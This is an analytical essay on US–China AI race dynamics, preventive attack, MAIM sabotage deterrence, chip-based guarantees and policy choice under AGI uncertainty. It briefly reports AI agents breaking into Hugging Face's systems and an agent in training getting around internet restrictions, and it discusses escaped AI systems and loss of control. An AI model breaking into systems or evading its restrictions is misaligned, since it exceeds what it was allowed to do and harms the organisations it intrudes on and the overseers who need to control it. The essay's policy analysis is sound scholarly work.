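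Shortening a dangerous period helps only if the danger per year doesn't rise too much. If the ambiguous period lasted 20 years, with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the total risk would be about 18%. Halving the period at the same yearly risk would reduce this to about 10%, but if haste tripled the yearly risk to 3%, the total would be about 26%. Kreps gives reasons to think that a shorter period would leave less time for misunderstandings, but she doesn't show that the yearly risk would stay low during a race.

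Her case for openness is stronger. Governments could publish test results and let others track their large computing clusters whether AI advances slowly or quickly. Brundage wants much the same measures. He adds that the United States and China should each want the other's best models to be well protected, because thieves could pass stolen models on to smaller states and terrorists.

Kreps admits that a state could fall behind if it discloses its progress while its rival hides its own. The collection's editors think the dispute depends partly on whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely. The leading companies have become more secretive about how they train their models, which suggests that it does. A fast, open race may therefore be harder to arrange than a fast, secretive one or a slower, open one.

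### When the competitors are states

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models the United States and China. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state gains by sabotaging the other whatever the other does. They end up sabotaging each other, although both would be better off cooperating and would grow fastest that way. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play, and the option of striking first, each of which makes the situation less stable. The two states can have reason to cooperate on non-proliferation only when Root adds growing risks to both, such as misuse, misalignment or the spread of dangerous AI.

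An invented example shows why shared risk can have this effect. Each state gets 3 points if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. A state then gains one point by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. But if each act of sabotage also raised the risk of a shared disaster enough to lower each state's average score by more than one point, neither would gain from it.

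Root's result on repeated play is surprising because repetition often helps people cooperate by letting them punish cheating in the next round. A plausible explanation is that AGI could end the game, so a state that expects to win outright in the next round has little reason to fear punishment afterwards.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three ways a race could go badly for a state that joins it: its rival could win, the race could cause a war, or humanity could lose control of superintelligent AI. States faced the first two dangers in earlier arms races, but the third is new, and it means a state could lose even if it reached superintelligence first.

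They expect racing to raise this third risk by leaving less time and money for safety research, encouraging secrecy, and making it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. The least careful developer could also decide the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be about 40%. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom they quote, warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. Accepting such a risk would correspond to a very high $e$ in the Armstrong model.

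Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion from the risk of misalignment, arguing that a large American lead would leave time to slow down near the end and make the system safe. The Armstrong model partly supports him, since doubling the gap, $d$, from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. But a larger lead has this benefit only if the leader uses it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would do so, and add that China might not wait passively while the lead grew. If a larger gap also made the follower more afraid of losing, $e$ would rise too. Increasing $d$ from 0.2 to 0.3 would not reduce the risk if it also raised $e$ from 0.5 to 0.75.

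Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and they take the US government's permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China as a sign that it hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either. The evidence on China's aims is mixed, as described earlier, so their doubts are reasonable but not conclusive. If they are right, talk of a race could help cause one, because a government that expects its rival to seek dominance has more reason to hurry.

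### Developers' restraint in 2026

Anthropic's revised safety policy is close to what the Armstrong model would predict. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In the model's terms, the company would give up some of its lead $d$ for safety, and would have little to give up when rivals were close.

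The training pauses later that year fit the model less well, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic waited for an agreement with its rivals. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September it paused training and other tool-based work with its most capable models, after an agent in training got around internet restrictions. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

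This looks more like the restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader pauses until safety catches up. But the companies had other reasons to stop, because they had broken into other organisations' systems and further incidents could have brought lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. The pauses were also short compared with a race that may last years. By December, Britain's AI Security Institute had tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The episode shows that a leading developer can stop for some weeks after a visible failure, but it is little evidence of whether a company would pause if that meant losing its lead.

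In September Dario Amodei proposed slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". The letter urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies.

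An executive risks very little by publicly supporting a slowdown, and his support doesn't show that his company would slow down alone. Amodei's offer to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, which Altman pledged to match, is more substantial. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint becomes easier when rivals learn about new capabilities sooner. Evaluators could help in this way if they were free to tell others what they saw. Otherwise, they could only improve safety within each company.

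The accord that Trump signed with six technology companies at the White House on 29 September has a similar limitation. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force, according to press reports. Such measures could catch a company that breaks its own rules, but they don't remove the fear that a careful company will lose to a careless one, particularly if the careless one is in a country that hasn't signed.

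### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese officials held the first AI dialogue in a new series in September, during trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. Trump and Xi then met in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for a line for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders backed such a channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The name is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence"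 for AI in general, including present systems.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover shared testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These are modest versions of the transparency that Kreps wants. Shared tests would give both governments a similar idea of what a model can do, and an alert could stop one of them from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack. But neither measure would reveal a model that a government chose to hide.

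Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement didn't appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. According to a more general account by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

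Even Bessent's descriptions of the agreement differ. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says people will be involved in "any military decisions" but later says only that "no major military operation" will start without a person. Under the second version, a general could order an attack and leave the choice of every target to a machine. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations if nobody defined which decisions must stay with people.

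The understanding is compatible with continued racing, as Bessent said, and he wants American laboratories to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. During his trip, Trump also rejected any "globalist regulation" that might stifle AI. So far the two governments have agreed where neither expects to lose much ground, and have not agreed to limit the speed of development. This fits Root's finding that shared dangers can support limited cooperation, but two governments that merely wanted to look responsible would do the same.

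The US and Chinese governments set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Setting a date for a joint test, or naming an office on each side that must answer alerts, would show more commitment than another statement of principle. An agreement to slow down would require much more, because each government would have to detect a secret training run early enough to respond.

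## Preventive attack, sabotage and crisis escalation before AGI

A government that discovers a rival's secret AGI project in time could protest, negotiate, try to catch up or attack. In a preventive attack, a state uses force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Against an AI project, this could range from launching a missile strike on a data centre to bribing an engineer to spoil a training run.

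Preventive attacks need explaining because war is destructive. If two governments agree that one of them would win with a probability of 60%, they could give that government 60% of whatever they disagree about and avoid the destruction. They may fail to do this because one of them misjudges the other's strength. But war can also start between governments that understand each other perfectly, if one is about to become much stronger.

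### A promise nobody can enforce

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains preventive war as a commitment problem. Nobody can enforce a rising state's promise not to use its later strength to demand more. Both states would prefer such a guarantee to fighting, according to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* on Political Violence at a Glance, but they know it would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. The declining state may therefore fight to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it never expects an invasion.

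Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and endangered Austria-Hungary, even if it never attacked. Russian leaders might have gladly promised restraint, but Austria could not have held them to it. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, though Fearon doesn't claim that it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

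His argument can be put in a simple model. Two states compete for a good worth 1 in every period, such as the income from a disputed region. The declining state would win a war now with probability $p$, but from the next period on only with the lower probability $q$. The winner keeps the whole good for ever. A payoff one period later is worth a fraction $d$ of the same payoff today, so 1 per period for ever is worth $1/(1-d)$. War also does lasting damage that costs the declining state $c$ per period. Fighting now is therefore worth

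$$\frac{p-c}{1-d}$$

If the declining state waits, the most it can get in this period is the whole good. From the next period on, the rising state will offer just enough to stop it from fighting, which is $q-c$ per period. Waiting is therefore worth at most

$$1+\frac{d\,(q-c)}{1-d}$$

The declining state attacks if the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to

$$p-dq>(1-d)(1+c)$$

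Suppose $p=0.5$, $d=0.9$ and $c=0.2$. The right-hand side is then 0.12, and the state attacks if $q$ is below about 0.42. If $q$ is 0.3, the rising state would have to hand over 2.1 units of the good in the first period to keep the peace, but only one unit is available. If the same fall from 0.5 to 0.3 took ten periods, it would have to hand over only 0.48 in the first, and the states would never fight. A sudden shift is dangerous because the rising state can't hand over enough in advance, and its rival won't trust it to hand over the rest later.

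With $c=5$, which could stand for nuclear war, the declining state never attacks. Any $c$ above 0.4 deters it in this example. The rising state can't demand more than the whole good, so waiting is always worth at least the 1 unit available in the first period.

That conclusion assumes the declining state has nothing to lose except the good. If it expected conquest or destruction, it might accept a terrible war to prevent that. In the example with $c=5$, it would attack if it expected losses of more than about 5.1 per period after the shift, which is slightly worse than the war itself. Nuclear weapons therefore deter preventive attack more reliably when the declining state expects to become poorer and weaker than when it expects to be conquered or destroyed.

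Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalises the argument. Bargaining breaks down when one side's power grows in a single period by more than the two sides would jointly save by not fighting. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes all the demands and keeps that whole saving. Powell lets the declining state make the offers and assumes that war destroys a fraction of the good. If war destroys a fifth of it, a state with the same $p$ and $d$ attacks only if $q$ falls below about 0.17. The figure of 0.42 therefore depends on the model's assumptions, but in both versions the danger comes from large, fast shifts in power.

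### Could AI shift power that fast?

Present AI seldom changes the odds of a war between great powers within a year, because rivals copy each new model within months, while armies need years to buy equipment and retrain. Even rapid economic growth may be too slow to provoke an attack. Suppose, very crudely, that a state's chance of winning equals its share of two economies' joint output, that both start equal, and that a period is one year. If one grows at 10% and the other at 3%, the slower state's share falls to about 48% in the first year. If the leader grows at 30% instead, that share falls to 44%, still above the example's 42% threshold. The leader would have to grow by about 41% a year to provoke an attack.

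AGI could change this in two ways. If it doubled the leader's economy in a year, the rival's share would fall to 34%. It could also find a weapon, or a way into the rival's military networks, that changed the odds of winning a war before the economy had grown at all. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, the leader still couldn't safely conquer a nuclear rival in either case, but it could demand more in disputes that nobody would fight a nuclear war over.

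The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's own military investments rather than from ordinary economic growth. If a rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it. If not, the state may be tempted to build the weapon in secret, and the rival may attack on weak evidence. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active programme to build weapons of mass destruction. An AGI project is also a deliberate investment, so a government that could observe it might be able to stop it with a threat, but a government that could only guess might attack the wrong project.

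Powell describes another motive for preventive war that doesn't require a sudden shift in power. Deterring a strong rival costs money every year, and a successful war would end that expense. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the indefinite cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union could drive America to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". He did not start such a war, but an AI race that consumed a growing share of both rivals' economies could create the same temptation.

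The state with AGI might also be the attacker. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that war is unlikely overall, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The model provides a possible explanation. Suppose a state with AGI has a 0.9 probability of winning a war now, but only 0.5 after its rival catches up. With $d=0.9$, it would attack if $c$ were below 0.8, twice the cost that an equally matched state would accept. In terms of the CNAS phases, the months after one state gets AGI could be more dangerous than the months before.

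*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also applies Fearon's theory but finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. The theory doesn't settle this disagreement, because the risk depends on how quickly leaders expect power to shift and what they think a stronger rival would do to them.

### Beliefs about AGI can be enough

Governments will have to decide whether to attack before they know what AGI can do. Suppose a declining state believes with probability $b$ that its rival's project will reduce its chance of victory from 0.5 to 0.25, and otherwise expects no change. Its expected chance of victory in a later war is then $q=0.5-0.25b$, which it weighs against fighting now. With $d=0.9$ and $c=0.2$ as before, it attacks if $b$ is above about 31%. It may therefore attack a project that would have failed completely.

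Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who wrote a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how fast it arrives or what it actually does. This differs from Kreps's worry about ambiguous capabilities, because two governments could share the same false belief about AGI and still fight over it. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential. But he admits that governments influence such beliefs less than companies do, and companies often have reason to exaggerate to attract investment.

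Mueller also points out that a frightened government would still have to decide that an attack was worthwhile. China's leaders might prefer to let American companies do the expensive research, and then steal the results and use them better. An attack on American laboratories would then destroy what they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

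He divides the ways to discourage an attack into three groups, which correspond closely to the model's three main quantities. The third column of the table, which is not from his chapter, shows this correspondence.

| Response | Examples | Effect on a possible attacker | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Spare data centres, better computer security | Lowers $p$, since an attack is less likely to succeed | The defender pays in advance, and the attacker can choose the weakest point |
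| Punishment | A threat to retaliate | Raises $c$ | It requires knowing who attacked, and leaders may not carry out a costly threat |
| Reassurance | Transparency, shared technology | Raises the $q$ that the attacker expects | Suspicious rivals may not believe it, and sharing may strengthen them |

Denial works poorly if an attack costs almost nothing. If a cyberattack cost 1 million dollars and success were worth 10 billion to the attacker, it would pay to try whenever the chance of success was better than one in 10,000. Retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race, because that state might be happy to see both countries lose their best AI laboratories. Its rival would have to threaten something worse.

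The three responses can also undermine one another. A country can't fully protect its data centres and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival. Mueller therefore favours measures that barely interfere with the other responses, such as backup facilities and better methods of identifying attackers.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose basing stability on the threat of preventive attack. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, quotes their central prediction that "states will act to disable threatening AI projects". The methods could range from secretly degrading a training run to physically damaging the data centre. Each state would expect others to sabotage any bid it made for dominance, so none would attempt one.

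Hendrycks and his co-authors think rivals would have a reason to act against a superintelligence project whether it succeeded or failed. Other states would be at the owner's mercy if it kept control of the superintelligence, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. Their strategy combines the threat of sabotage with continued competition in AI and measures to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, but Mazarr regards sabotage as its core.

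The strategy depends on states being able to detect a dangerous project before it succeeds. Governments can see large data centres from space and recruit spies inside companies, but they would also have to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from ordinary training. Suppose 5% of a rival's largest training runs are dangerous, and intelligence services correctly identify 90% of these but also raise a false alarm over 10% of the harmless ones. Only about a third of their alarms would be correct. A government might act on such alarms if sabotage would only delay its rival by a few weeks, but they would be a poor basis for firing missiles.

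Sabotage also has to delay the project for long enough to matter. Secret interference is attractive because it can make a long training run fail without destroying a building, but a developer that keeps copies of its work can restart elsewhere. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq responded with a larger, secret effort to build a bomb. A single attack on a data centre might likewise persuade the victim to hide its next project and spread it across several sites.

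Anonymity protects a saboteur from retaliation, but a victim that thinks its software failed on its own won't know that it is meant to stop. If the victim suspects sabotage but blames the wrong country, it could retaliate against an innocent government. The saboteur could reveal itself privately, but the victim might then feel obliged to respond.

Soon after the proposal appeared, Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND objected that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also saw no obvious threshold for an attack, and thought intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war. They added that a state might try to reach superintelligence before its rival could react, then use it to block the attack. They worried most that both governments would watch each other so anxiously that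 a misunderstanding could start a war.

The first objection is strong against a threat to destroy a country's entire AI sector, but weaker against a threat to spoil its few largest training runs. The objection about thresholds is harder to answer. A vague threshold might make developers cautious, but it would also let each government persuade itself that its own project was acceptable and the other's was not.

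In a reply to their critics, quoted in Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja maintain that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them" (ASI being artificial superintelligence). If they are right, rejecting MAIM would not remove governments' temptation to sabotage. But this doesn't show that announcing a threat of sabotage would make governments safer. A government can acknowledge that its rival might be tempted to attack and still try to reduce that temptation.

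Mazarr also rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither superpower could escape retaliation by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on each side preparing to strike first. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so no single moment would give one state complete dominance. The model supports this part of his argument, since a decline spread over ten periods never led to war. His case for relying on restraint would be much weaker if progress came in one large step.

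### Preparing to absorb a shock

Mazarr's alternative, called Resilient Equilibrium, combines formal promises between states not to attack each other's AI projects with good intelligence gathering, continued investment in AI, and protection against many kinds of AI-related harm. Resilience is its most important part. A country with dispersed data centres and reliable backups would lose less from sabotage, and better computer security would also help against terrorists and escaped AI systems. The policy would therefore be useful even if he is wrong about the rivalry between states.

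Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a related proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. According to RAND's summary, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and learn to quickly counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race to AGI or limit its speed. It would try to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options open as possible afterwards. The name recalls nuclear forces that can ride out an enemy's first strike and so don't need to fire in a hurry.

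Rideout could reduce the danger of an attack by either side. A resilient AI industry makes an attack by a frightened rival less likely to succeed. If the United States were confident it could cope with a Chinese lead, it would also have less reason to attack China. In the example with $q=0.3$, the motive to attack disappears if the chance of winning now falls from 0.5 to just under 0.39, or if the expected chance of winning later rises to about 0.43.

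However, hardening can create the kind of sudden shift it is meant to make less dangerous. Suppose a rival has a 50% chance of stopping a project today but expects that chance to fall to 30% next year, when new defences are ready. The rival then has a reason to attack this year. Protecting facilities from the start would be safer than announcing a large programme that leaves them exposed for another year.

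### Promising not to use overwhelming power

Patell and Guest explore how the United States could reassure states that fear for their survival. They define "trampling" as using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's existence, and "restraint" as a strategy of credibly promising not to. They don't assume that AI will bring such an advantage, but an adversary might attack merely because it thought AI could. They argue that avoiding such a war would benefit the United States even if it could win.

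They find that AGI makes two familiar credibility problems worse. The first is that a government can gain more from breaking a promise than it loses in reputation. Suppose a government with an overwhelming advantage would gain 100 units by breaking its promise and lose only 5 in reputation. An aggressive government would make the promise, wait until it had the advantage, and then break it, so other governments couldn't infer its intentions from the promise. The second is that intentions change. Voters may elect a more aggressive leader, or the present one may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

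Public promises are a particularly weak remedy for these problems. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments usually punish broken promises by refusing to cooperate later, but a state with overwhelming power might no longer need their cooperation.

The task is easier if adversaries are uncertain. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is an 80% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 70% chance that the United States would get it first, and an 80% chance that Washington would then use it against them. The combined chance of disaster is then 45%. If American measures reduced the chance of hostile use to 50%, the combined chance would fall to 28%. That is below the 31% at which the declining state attacked in the earlier example, although that threshold was invented and real ones would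 differ between governments. The promise would also need to last only a few years if China expected to catch up by then.

Patell and Guest's options include rules on who may use the most powerful systems, changes to war powers, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave. They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make trampling very difficult or impossible. Such guarantees are more promising in principle because an adversary wouldn't have to trust the intentions of whoever later governed the United States, but they are harder to build.

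This kind of restraint solves only part of Fearon's problem. A powerful America that never threatened China's existence could still demand better terms on trade, technology or Taiwan. In 1914, Austria and Germany feared what Russia might do in the Balkans, not their own immediate destruction. A promise not to threaten a country's survival could prevent the most desperate attacks but still leave governments with lesser reasons to fight.

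Fearon also suggests that the rising state could give up or share some of the sources of its new strength. European powers sometimes accepted that a state that gained territory should let the others gain some too. The equivalent for AI could be sharing chips or access to a model. But a country might refuse a demand to give up its chips because it fears that its rival would use them to press for more. Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because its leaders feared that Stalin would do this.

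### Promises built into chips

Governments that can't trust one another's promises might rely on equipment that limits what each can do. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with an additional processor that can make verifiable claims about the chip's past and future use. A secure enclosure would protect against tampering. Some versions could also block uses that break agreed rules. In the preventive-war model, such a guarantee could keep $q$ high without relying on the leading state's later goodwill.

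Rivals would first have to trust the design. American intelligence is suspected of deliberately weakening an encryption standard that others adopted. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could examine an existing design together or develop a new one. The states could also use two processors, one from each bloc, and have the chip lock itself if the outputs differed. Each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since the bloc building them would want them to be hard to open.

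An international body would supervise production and keep a register of important chips and data centres. Its inspectors might examine one finished device in every thousand in great detail. If a cheater had altered $n$ chips, the chance that inspectors would examine at least one of them is

$$1-0.999^{\,n}$$

The chance of detection is 63% for 1,000 altered chips but only about 10% for 100. Random checks are therefore much better at revealing a large secret training project than a small theft. Aarne and Petrie note that a thief might need to compromise only one device to take a powerful model out of the protected system. They propose further checks, such as supervised factories and the random allocation of chips to customers, so that a cheater would have to defeat more than one.

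The greatest weakness may be time. Governments would have to agree on a design, manufacture it, and deal with the powerful chips already in use. If AGI arrived before they finished, the guarantees would cover only part of the world's computing power. A state with AGI might also design and build new chips outside the system, so the guarantee would last only until that state could replace the protected chips. Still, a few years of protection could be valuable if the rival used them to catch up.

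### Crises at machine speed

A dispute over AI could also become a war that neither side planned. Powell shows that an advantage to striking first creates the same commitment problem as a rising rival, because a state that keeps negotiating gives the other the chance to strike. Suppose two patient, evenly matched states each have a 60% chance of winning if they attack first and a 40% chance if they are attacked. If war would destroy less than about 17% of what was in dispute, no peaceful division would be safe from a surprise attack. If it would destroy more, they could still agree, but on a narrower range of divisions than if striking first gave no advantage.

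Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. He finds no evidence that the leaders of 1914 reasoned this way, even though many believed that attacking gave an advantage. He thinks a first-strike advantage makes other causes of war more dangerous. AI could have this effect if it let one side disable the other's communications at the start of a crisis, since a government that feared this would want to use its forces before losing control of them.

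Automated decisions could leave less time to discover a mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. He was right. Suppose that people need ten minutes on average to recognise a false alarm, with the actual time varying at random. If $w$ is the number of minutes before the response begins, the chance that they recognise it too late is

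$$e^{-w/10}$$

The risk per alarm is about 5% with half an hour available, 37% with ten minutes, and 90% with one minute. AI could help if it also made checking faster. If both the response and the check became ten times as fast, the risk per alarm would stay the same. But some checks depend on a second radar or a telephone call to the other government, which a faster computer can't speed up much.

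Automated systems can also react to each other. On 6 May 2010, computerised trading helped drive American share prices down by several per cent within minutes. A futures exchange in Chicago then automatically halted trading in an important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Two rival armies have no such exchange to impose a pause on them, so they would have to agree on a pause in advance and trust each other not to exploit it.

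A government may still want an automatic response because it makes a threat more believable. Mueller notes that removing people from the decision is the most extreme way to do this, as in the doomsday machine that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined. An enemy then couldn't hope that a frightened president would change his mind, but nobody could stop the machine after a false alarm either.

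AI incidents could also be mistaken for deliberate attacks. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese military laboratory instead, Washington might honestly have denied knowing about it, and Beijing might not have believed the denial. The planned alert channel would help only if OpenAI discovered the cause before either government responded. Keeping people involved in military decisions would not help unless they had time to investigate.

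### What AI inspectors could and could not solve

AI could also help governments monitor one another. A system that compared satellite images, electricity use and chip shipments might notice a secret project months before human analysts did. Earlier detection wouldn't solve Fearon's problem by itself, because the states in his model already know everything about each other, including how much stronger one will become, and they still fight. Monitoring helps if it reveals a project early enough for the other side to respond with something less than war.

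By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, a government would have less reason to start a secret bid for dominance if it knew that its rival would discover the bid early. The rival would then have less reason to attack on suspicion alone. Early detection could also divide one large shift in power into several smaller ones, because the two governments could renegotiate after each step.

An AI inspector might also reduce the secrecy problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe. A human inspector remembers what he sees in a military data centre. The two sides could instead let an AI program examine everything, allow it to report only whether the owner had kept the agreement, and then erase it. The same method might let a state prove that it had a capability without revealing how it worked. In 1904 Japan had good reason to think its forces were stronger than Russia believed, but explaining why would have exposed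 its plans. A state that had found a flaw in its rival's networks would have the same difficulty, because the rival could repair the flaw once it knew about it.

Both governments would have to trust the inspector, but a hidden instruction could make it overlook its maker's violations. One solution is for each side to supply its own inspector, an arrangement similar to Aarne and Petrie's paired processors. If each inspector independently detects 80% of violations, the two together miss 4%. But if each wrongly accuses an honest state in 5% of inspections, at least one of them will do so in almost 10%. An accusation should therefore lead to a second inspection, and people should have enough time to examine the evidence before either government acts.

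## How to weigh present evidence and AGI scenarios in policy decisions

A government that decides this year whether to license models, pay for inspectors or restrict a rival's chips can't know whether AGI is three years away or thirty. It also can't wait to find out, because many of its options take years to set up. It can still compare them in four steps:

1. List the scenarios that are likely or serious enough to matter.
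2. Estimate how much each policy would be worth in each scenario.
3. Find the parameter whose value changes which policy is best.
4. Ask what evidence would settle that parameter, and whether it could arrive in time.

Suppose a ministry can either license powerful new models (policy A) or let developers release them freely (policy B). Using invented values, A is worth 4 if AGI doesn't arrive while the policy is in force and 6 if it does. B is worth 6 without AGI, because developers avoid the cost and delay of licences, but −10 with it. If the probability of AGI is $p$, A has an expected value of $4+2p$ and B of $6-16p$. A is therefore better when

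$$4+2p>6-16p,\quad\text{which means}\quad p>\frac{1}{9}$$

The ministry only needs to know whether $p$ is above or below about 11%, so an official who puts it at 20% and one who puts it at 90% should both choose A. A perfect forecast would help the first official much more, raising the expected value from 4.4 to 6, compared with from 5.8 to 6 for the second.

The threshold falls as the possible loss grows. In the table, only the value of B with AGI changes.

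| Value of B if AGI arrives | A is better if the probability of AGI is above |
|---|---|
| 5 | 67% |
| 0 | 25% |
| −10 | 11% |
| −100 | 1.9% |
| −1,000,000 | 0.0002% |

The ministry may learn more from studying whether AGI would favour attackers or defenders than from forecasting when AGI will arrive. Suppose B is worth −10 only if AGI favours attackers, and 8 if it favours defenders. If $p$ is the probability of AGI and $r$ is the chance that AGI would favour attackers, A is better only when $p \times r$ is above 1/9. If $r$ is 5%, $p \times r$ can't exceed 5%, so B is better however likely AGI is.

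The ministry could also start with B and switch to A when it sees AGI coming. Suppose a timely switch earns the same 6 as starting with A, and a late one leaves the ministry with −10. If $p$ is 20%, this plan beats A if the ministry has more than a 50% chance of switching in time. The plan doesn't work for irreversible decisions, such as publishing a model's weights.

### When a tiny probability decides everything

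In the last row of the table, a one in 500,000 chance of AGI is enough to justify licences. By the same reasoning, anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster could justify almost any policy. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and there are several replies to it.

One reply is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, but small risks can add up. If a government ignores every risk below one in a million and makes a thousand independent decisions that each carry a risk just under that cutoff, it accepts a total risk of nearly one in a thousand. Another reply is that very small chances of disaster usually exist on both sides of a decision. A licensing office might help a future dictator, and if that outcome were as bad and as likely as the disaster the office prevents, the two would cancel out.

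Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, questions the size of the stakes. To illustrate his model, suppose each century that humanity survives is worth 1 and each carries a 20% risk of extinction. The expected value of the future is then 4, and removing this century's risk raises it to 5. If the risk is only 1% per century, removing it for this century raises the value from 99 to 100. The gain is 1 in both cases because the later risks remain. It becomes enormous only if humanity soon reaches a much safer period. Someone who expects a well-controlled superintelligence to bring about that period can still argue that the stakes are high, but must also defend that expectation.

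The most direct reply to the objection is that most informed estimates of the probability of AGI aren't tiny. But the expected benefit of a policy meant to prevent extinction also depends on how likely AGI is to cause extinction and how much the policy would help. Multiplying these factors can still produce a very small number that nobody can estimate well.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reject such calculations for AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. There is no such record or precise model for AI catastrophes, so estimates of their probability are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. This objection matters most when the estimates fall on both sides of the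 threshold. If they range from 20% to 90%, the ministry can choose A without settling who is right, but if they range from 0.1% to 50%, the calculation doesn't help it decide.

Narayanan and Kapoor would instead choose policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong. In the example, this rule selects A, but it would do so even if AGI were almost impossible. They also think that restrictions like A can do real harm. If A were worth −3 without AGI, neither policy would meet the rule, and the ministry would still have to judge the probability of AGI. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the summary of a 2026 interview with the philosopher, lists a related planning mistake, choosing the plan that minimises regret over the one that maximises impact.

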